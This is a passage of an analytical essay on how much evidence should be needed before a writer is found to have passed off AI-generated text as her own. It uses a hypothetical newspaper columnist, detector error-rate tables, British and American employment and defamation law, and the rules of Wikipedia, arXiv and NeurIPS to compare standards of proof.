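The formula also gives different thresholds for different actions. Asking a writer for her drafts takes an hour or so of her time if she is innocent, so a fairly weak suspicion can justify it. Dismissing her requires much stronger evidence, and publicly calling her a fraud probably requires stronger evidence still.

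### A columnist with a score of 90 per cent

An invented case is useful for comparing rules. A newspaper forbids its staff to draft articles with AI. A detector labels 90 per cent of a columnist's latest piece as AI-generated. She denies using AI. She has a version history for the opening third, and says she wrote the rest on her phone during a train journey and pasted it in. The column contains no invented quotations or leftover chatbot phrases.

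The probability that she is guilty depends heavily on the detector. Suppose models write 5 per cent of such columns, and honest writers are twice as likely as dishonest ones to have partial drafts like hers. Bayes' rule then gives these results.

| Detector | Detection rate | False positive rate | Chance that she is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 90% | 5% | 32% |
| Fair | 95% | 1% | 71% |
| Very good | 95% | 1 in 1,000 | 96% |

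On the balance of probabilities, the newspaper would clear her in the first row and find against her in the other two. At a threshold of 91 per cent, it would find against her only in the last. The detector's score is 90 per cent in every row, so an editor who mistakes the score for a probability would think the case almost equally strong in all three.

Even the 96 per cent depends on how many of the columns were written by models. If it were only 1 in 100, the figure would fall to 83 per cent. The editor would then clear her because her colleagues rarely use AI, which has nothing to do with how she wrote the column.

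Legal philosophers have long worried about evidence of this sort. L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom had paid. Any spectator picked at random is more likely than not to have sneaked in, yet few people think a court should make him pay on that basis. The case against the columnist is stronger because the detector examined her own words, but part of the 96 per cent comes from how other columnists behave.

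### What a British employer has to show

A British tribunal would consider what a reasonable employer, editor or reader would conclude from the evidence, rather than how likely the columnist was to have used AI. This reasonable-person test comes from *British Home Stores v Burchell*, a late-1970s case about a shop worker whom the company suspected of dishonesty over staff purchases. Under the test, the tribunal considers whether the employer genuinely believed in the misconduct, had reasonable grounds for that belief, and had investigated as much as was reasonable.

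The Scottish employment tribunal's judgment in *Mr J Caird v British Telecommunications Plc*, heard in October 2025, shows how tribunals now apply the *Burchell* test. The employer must prove its reason for the dismissal, but neither side has to prove that the dismissal was reasonable or unreasonable. Employment Cases Update's *British Telecommunications PLC v Daniels* explains that the employer had to prove all three parts of the test only from 1978 to 1980, though many people still quote *Burchell* as if that were the law.

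The newspaper would fail the test of genuine belief if it dismissed the columnist only to end criticism on social media. It might also fail if an editor had left the judgment to software. Rhodes and Hornsey (2026), in *Generative AI and dismissal*, warn that a manager who asks a chatbot whether an employee is guilty may be unable to show that the belief was the manager's own, and that the other side can probably obtain the prompts and answers. If the same applies to detector reports, an editor who ran five detectors and mentioned only the one that flagged the column would have to hand over the other four results.

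Whether the newspaper had reasonable grounds would depend on which detector it used and whether the editor understood the result. A flag from a poor detector would be weak grounds even if the editor sincerely believed it.

A reasonable investigation would surely include some easy checks, such as looking at the notes on the columnist's phone, comparing the draft she submitted with the published column, running the detector on her older work and asking her to explain the piece. The dismissal would be hard to defend if the newspaper skipped all of these. The law firm Anthony Collins noted, about a case involving two nurses, that an employer must take particular care when a finding could damage someone's reputation or ability to work in their field. Thompsons' *Salford Royal NHS Foundation Trust v Roldan* likewise reports that tribunals must take the seriousness of the consequences into account.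 A public finding that a columnist passed off a chatbot's work as her own could well end her career.

The charge also has to be precise. In the BT case, the company dismissed a call-centre worker over messages he had posted in workplace chats. One manager rejected a charge about one of the messages, but another effectively revived it on appeal. The dismissal letter also relied on a conversation that was not among the original charges. The tribunal found that neither manager could say clearly what the allegations were, ruled the dismissal unfair and awarded the worker nearly £11,000. By the same principle, if a newspaper charges the columnist with having AI write her column, it should not dismiss her for accepting a chatbot's grammar corrections, or for lying about them, unless it first puts that charge to her.

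An innocent employee can still lose despite these safeguards. The tribunal asks whether the belief and the penalty fell within the range of responses open to a reasonable employer, and reasonable employers may differ. In *Burchell*, the appeal judge said that a conclusion reached on the balance of probabilities would always be reasonable. A careful newspaper with a fair detector could therefore lawfully dismiss the columnist on a 71 per cent probability of guilt, although the ten-to-one rule would clear her.

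### When the evidence is only statistical

The closest precedent for dismissal over a detector score may be the case of Heather Turner, a senior conductor at East Midlands Trains. The company dismissed her after concluding that she had manipulated her ticket machine to produce tickets it recorded as not issued, and had then sold them. Employment Cases Update's *Turner v East Midlands Trains Ltd* (2012) reports that there was no direct evidence of this. The company relied on how often her machine recorded such tickets in a sample of 36 weeks, according to Thompsons' *Engaging article 8*.

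Solicitors Journal's *Train conductor sacked for selling fake tickets cannot rely on human rights* reports that Turner's lawyer argued that a proper investigation could have shown the statistics to be unreliable. The Court of Appeal rejected Turner's appeal and held that the ordinary test was enough even when a dismissal affected the employee's right to a private life.

So British law doesn't forbid employers from dismissing someone on statistics alone. But Turner's employer had months of records of what happened on her own machine, whereas a detector score for one column is an inference from style. The newspaper's evidence would be closer to the company's if it scanned a year of the columnist's work and found that flagged text began to rise sharply in a particular month. It would also have to consider innocent explanations for the rise.

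### Rulings on suspected AI writing

No British tribunal appears to have published a decision on whether an employer fairly dismissed someone for passing off AI-generated text as their own. Judges have commented on suspected AI writing mostly because people now use chatbots to prepare their own cases. In a case about vegan beliefs, a judge thought AI had written four documents totalling 47 pages. Law Gazette quotes her complaint that they were long, repetitive and sometimes hard to understand. In another, about a worker who had complained of mouldy cheese, the judge found the claimant's oral arguments vague compared with the written submissions prepared with ChatGPT, and worried that she did not understand her own claim, Law Gazette reports. Neither judge had to decide how much the chatbot had written, because they were concerned with whether the documents helped and whether the claimant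 understood them.

When accused students sue, American courts usually review the school's decision without deciding who wrote the essay. A New York court reviewed whether Adelphi University had acted rationally and followed its own rules when it found against a student, Orion Newby. The court annulled the finding because it saw no valid basis for it. In 2024 a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to intervene for a high-school pupil whose teachers had the document's revision history and citations to nonexistent books, as well as a detector's flag. These rulings suggest that an institution needs reasons it can explain, but they don't establish how much weight a detector's score deserves.

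If someone offered a detector's result as expert evidence in federal court, the judge would apply the *Daubert* standard, which considers whether other people can test the method, whether experts have reviewed and accepted it, what its error rate is, and what standards govern its use. In *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, Mikros (2025) questions whether AI detectors meet this standard, citing high error rates for people writing in a second language. The best current detectors would do better on that point than those in older studies. But a company that changes its software every few months would still have to show that the published error rate applied to the version used in the case.

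### Union members, other employees and freelancers

Many American union contracts allow dismissal only for "just cause". If the union takes a dismissal to arbitration, the employer normally has to prove the misconduct. Arbitrators often accept the balance of probabilities, but some require clear and convincing evidence when the charge is dishonesty. Arbitration protects an innocent columnist better than *Burchell* does, because the arbitrator decides whether she actually used AI. If the evidence made it 71 per cent likely that she had, she could lose before a British tribunal but win before an arbitrator who required clear and convincing evidence.

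Arbitrators also commonly ask whether the employee knew the rule, whether the employer investigated fairly and whether it treated other people the same way. If Jo Tarnawsky had been a union member on Crikey's staff, its treatment of her might have failed the first test, since the editor conceded that nobody had sent her the guidelines.

Most American employees have no such contract and work "at will", which means their employer can dismiss them for almost any reason, including a mistaken belief that they used AI. Discrimination law still applies, so the columnist might have a claim if the newspaper had scanned only the work of its Black or foreign-born staff.

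Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Generative AI in the Employment Tribunal* (2026) notes that from January 2027 British employees will qualify sooner to claim unfair dismissal, and that the cap on compensation will be removed. It also reports that the number of open cases grew by 55 per cent in a year, so a columnist who was wrongly dismissed could wait a long time to clear her name.

Freelancers do not have these protections. If a client refuses to pay for a finished article because it believes AI wrote it, the freelancer can sue for the fee, and the client may then have to prove a breach of contract on the balance of probabilities. But winning the fee would not restore future work from that client, and future work was most of what copywriters such as Michael Berben lost.

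### What public accusers risk

An accuser who posts "AI wrote this column" may have to defend the statement in a defamation suit. In England, an accuser who relies on the defence of truth has to prove that the statement is true. In the United States, the writer normally has to prove it false if the subject is of public concern, and a well-known writer must also show that the accuser knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. A columnist whose only evidence is a denial and partial drafts could therefore win in London but lose in New York.

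An accuser is safer reporting a genuine detector result, with its date and the detector's version, than stating that the writer used AI. But even an accurate screenshot can imply more than the accuser can prove.

Accusers take a further risk when they contact the accused person's employer. WNYLRC's *Academic Integrity, Artificial Intelligence, and Faculty Liability*, a legal advice page for New York libraries and colleges, describes a hypothetical teacher who calls a student's employer while a plagiarism charge is pending and urges it to fire the student. If the charge proved false, the student could have a claim for defamation or interference with a contract. According to the page, a teacher who only followed the college's procedure would be fairly safe.

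### Wikipedia's rules

Wikipedia decides separately whether to delete a text and whether to punish its author, using different evidence for each. In August 2025, its editors adopted a rule that lets administrators delete some AI-generated pages without the usual week of discussion. The rule targets signs that any reasonable human review would have removed. Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* gives as examples a page containing "Here is your Wikipedia article on" and a computer science article that cited research on beetles.

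People can agree on this reasonable-person test. An administrator asks whether anyone who had read the page before posting it would have left that phrase in, and hardly anyone would say yes. The administrator doesn't have to guess who wrote the page from its rhythm or vocabulary.

Wikipedia's speedy deletion rule for LLM-generated pages was originally titled "LLM-generated pages without human review". By October 2026, Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing gave the title as "Unambiguously LLM-generated pages". Both titles describe pages where the evidence is easy to see. The advice page also states that a high detector percentage is not a valid ground for speedy deletion.

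In March 2026 Wikipedia's editors banned the use of language models to generate or rewrite articles, with exceptions for basic copyediting and translation. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that more than 40 editors took part in the discussion and most of them strongly supported the change. The ban covers much more than an administrator can prove under the speedy deletion rule, so the editors added a warning about punishing people, quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026): "More evidence than just stylistic or linguistic signs is needed to justify sanctions." The guideline recommends checking whether the text complies with Wikipedia's other policies.

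Weaker evidence can be enough when an editor already has a record of AI use. Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content allows others to remove such an editor's past contributions without reviewing each one. The editor must have been blocked for AI use, agreed to the clean-up or become inactive, or other editors must have agreed that removal is appropriate. The contributions must also match the timing and pattern of edits that were very likely AI-generated.

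This will sometimes remove sentences that a person wrote. But anyone can restore the text if they check it against its sources and take responsibility for it, and they don't have to prove that a person wrote it. The harm of a mistake is small and easy to reverse, so the threshold formula justifies acting on weaker evidence. A newspaper that dismisses somebody has no comparable way to reverse a mistake.

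### arXiv's one-year ban

arXiv, the website where many scientists post papers before peer review, allows authors to use language models but holds them responsible for the results. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a one-year ban for submissions containing "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors had not checked a model's output. 404 Media lists his examples, which include references to papers that don't exist and a chatbot's note telling the author to fill in real numbers from an experiment.

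"Incontrovertible" sounds stricter than "beyond reasonable doubt", but arXiv only has to prove that nobody read the paper carefully, which is much easier than proving that AI wrote it. A leftover note to the author almost proves that. A false reference is weaker evidence, because a careless author may have copied it from somebody else's bibliography. arXiv might still reasonably reject the paper, but the reference alone wouldn't show that its author had used a model.

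The procedure gives authors some protection. Analytics Insight reports that moderators flag a problem, section chairs confirm the evidence, and the authors can appeal. arXiv also uses an algorithm to find suspicious papers, but only to select them for a closer look. The consequences have been somewhat milder than Dietterich's announcement implied. He said that authors returning from a ban would have to get later papers accepted by a reputable peer-reviewed venue before submitting them to arXiv. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) in July that this requirement applies in a number of cases, depending on the reason for the suspension, and typically ends after three such papers.

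arXiv normally holds all co-authors jointly responsible for a paper, so an innocent physicist could be banned over references that a colleague added the night before. Joint responsibility applies only to people who agreed to be listed as authors, and arXiv says it would not suspend a team of thousands over one member's submission. Neither exception protects someone who agreed to be listed on a two-author paper and trusted the other author.

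Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) reports that research integrity experts approved of the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. The rule also does not catch authors who read the AI output and remove the obvious mistakes. This matters less for arXiv than it would for a literary prize, because arXiv permits AI use and mainly wants authors to check their papers.

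### The same column under different rules

If the columnist's piece were an encyclopedia article, a scientific paper or an essay, the same evidence would lead to very different results.

| Rule | Evidence that decides the matter | Result for the columnist |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia's speedy deletion | Obvious leftovers from a chatbot | No deletion |
| arXiv's ban | Proof that the authors didn't check a model's output | No ban |
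| The Authors Guild's "Human Authored" seal | Drafts, files or an admission showing that the author lied | Keeps the seal |
| LessWrong's filter | A detector score above the site's threshold | Rejection, unless a moderator reverses it |
| NeurIPS's 2026 position papers | A Pangram score of at least 90 per cent | Rejection, normally without appeal |

The first three rules protect her very well if she is innocent, but would also clear her if she is guilty and careful. The last two can catch a careful cheat, but would give little weight to her denial and partial drafts. For papers with lower scores, NeurIPS also treated an author's statement that they had not used AI as a ground for rejection. That reasoning is circular when only the score suggests the statement is false, and it is hardest on people who truthfully deny using AI.

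Rejecting a submission does less harm than dismissing an employee, so a website or conference can justify a lower standard of proof. That justification fails if the website or conference then publicly names the author as a cheat, because the lower standard was meant only for rejecting submissions.

Newsrooms and publishers have mostly written rules about what writers may do, rather than how sure an editor must be that a writer broke them. The New York Times's ban on AI use by contributors, for example, is very detailed but doesn't establish whether 71 per cent certainty is enough. In several of the 2026 newspaper cases this didn't matter, because the writers admitted using AI. Publishers' contracts also set no standard of proof, but if a publisher sued, a court would apply the balance of probabilities. Prize juries have even more freedom, since they can usually leave a book off a list without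 giving a reason. Union agreements on AI are mostly meant to limit what employers do with it, so an accused member is more likely to rely on the older just-cause clause.

### Would reasonable readers agree?

Some people want to settle accusations by asking what a reasonable reader would think. That reader could be judging whether the evidence shows that AI wrote the text, or whether the writer's use of AI was acceptable. Readers may agree on only one of these questions.

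Readers often disagree about style, as the urologists who judged research abstracts did, so the result of a "reasonable reader" test of the columnist's prose would depend on which reader the newspaper asked. Courts avoid part of this problem because their reasonable person is a standard that a judge applies to all the evidence. A newspaper could do something similar by removing the columnist's name, giving several editors the drafts, the detector's error rate and her reply, and asking each to decide separately. Disagreement among them would be a good reason not to dismiss her.

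Readers also disagree about acceptable use. In July 2026, developers of GHC, a compiler for the programming language Haskell, debated what to call text written with a model's help. Moritz Angermann proposed a scale from "human-written" to "machine-written". His "human-authored" category covered work that a person understands, revises and takes responsibility for, regardless of how its parts were first produced. Another participant, Tom (2026), replied that "the best way to take responsibility for every word is to write every word", but was happy for people to get ideas and structure from a model.

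Both positions are reasonable. If the columnist admitted that a chatbot had drafted the column from her notes and that she had revised every paragraph, she could be its author under Angermann's definition but not under Tom's. A poll of newspaper readers wouldn't settle the question, because they are also divided about articles written by AI. The newspaper has to choose a rule in advance and tell its writers. A reasonable-person test can then help decide whether someone broke that rule, but it can't substitute for having one.

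### A score may open an inquiry but never decide it

Many people on both sides of the dispute could accept a rule that a detector score alone is enough to start an inquiry but never enough to find against the writer. A finding would also require other evidence, such as an admission, a file, a witness or a leftover chatbot phrase. Scots criminal law similarly generally requires evidence from two independent sources.

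The rule would clear the columnist unless the inquiry found evidence against her. Her pasted text would justify asking for her phone, but would not count against her by itself, because her explanation is plausible and the newspaper can check it. If the phone held a draft typed during the train journey, her case would be strong. The newspaper would have the evidence it needed if it found a conversation in which a chatbot produced the same paragraphs.

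When a rule requires additional evidence to support a detector's flag, most of the protection depends on what counts as evidence. A reader's suspicion about the style is a poor choice because it isn't independent of the detector's score. A missing draft is a poor choice too. If either were enough, an editor could almost always find support for a flag, and the rule would protect hardly anyone.

A strict rule lets off some guilty writers, and how many depends on the detector. In the earlier example of 20,000 texts, the detector correctly flagged 950 AI-generated ones. Suppose that an inquiry finds independent evidence against 60 per cent of the guilty writers and, through some misunderstanding, against 5 per cent of the innocent ones (both percentages are invented). The publisher would then let off 380 guilty writers whom the score alone would have caught. The table shows how many innocent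 writers the rule would spare, and how much worse a wrongful finding must be than a missed one for the rule to be worthwhile.

| False positive rate | Innocent writers flagged | Spared by the rule | Wrongful finding must be worse by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 190 | About 180 | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 19 | About 18 | 21 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 2 | About 2 | 211 |

Anyone who thinks a wrongful finding is ten times as bad as a missed one should therefore support the rule for a detector with a 1 per cent error rate, but not for one with a 0.1 per cent error rate. Supporters of the rule seldom acknowledge this. As detectors improve, the rule protects fewer innocent people but still lets off about as many guilty people.

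The inquiry is still worth keeping for serious penalties, because a detector's average error rate may be badly wrong for a writer with an unusual style. The inquiry is also the writer's only chance to explain, and the score alone can't show that she broke a rule. For a dismissal or a public accusation of fraud, it isn't absurd to consider a false finding 50 or even 200 times as bad as a missed case. That ratio would be hard to defend for a rejected blog post, which the author can publish elsewhere the same day.

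### Judging the text whatever its origin

An editor could avoid the problem by asking only whether the text is accurate and good. Some software projects come close. A message on a developers' mailing list, *Tightening AI submission policy*, quotes a rule from the mapping project GDAL that allows mild help from a model if the contribution is "understood, accurate enough, and not overly verbose". Wiki Education, which teaches people to edit Wikipedia, took a similar view of some articles its participants wrote in 2025. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* explains that using AI wasn't necessarily a problem if the content was accurate.

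Under such a rule, the newspaper would check the columnist's facts and quotations, judge the quality of her argument, and leave the column online if it passed. Nobody could falsely accuse her of breaking a ban on AI, because there would be no ban. These checks would have caught the invented quotations in Steven Rosenbaum's book and the nonexistent books on the Chicago Sun-Times's summer reading list, and publishers could still punish such errors without proving that a chatbot was to blame.

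But checking takes time, and a model can produce text much faster than an editor can read it, as the editors of *Clarkesworld* found. The person who quoted GDAL's rule thought it was too weak, because people who are happy to use models tend not to think the problems are serious. That person also objected to asking humans to read any model-generated text.

Quality is also becoming a less useful filter as models improve. If a reviewer for STOC, a theoretical computer science conference, judged only the proof, they would have to accept a paper with a good proof even if its authors didn't understand it. That may be right for mathematics, where anyone can use a correct proof regardless of who found it.

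The approach suits opinion columns less well. Their readers usually want to know what a particular person believes, and they can't learn that by checking the facts. A client who pays a copywriter for original prose, or a jury that gives a prize for human writing, also cares how the text was written, which the finished text may not reveal. The client or jury could drop the requirement, as GDAL largely has. If they keep it, they will sometimes have to decide whether a writer broke it, and accept that some who did will get away with it.
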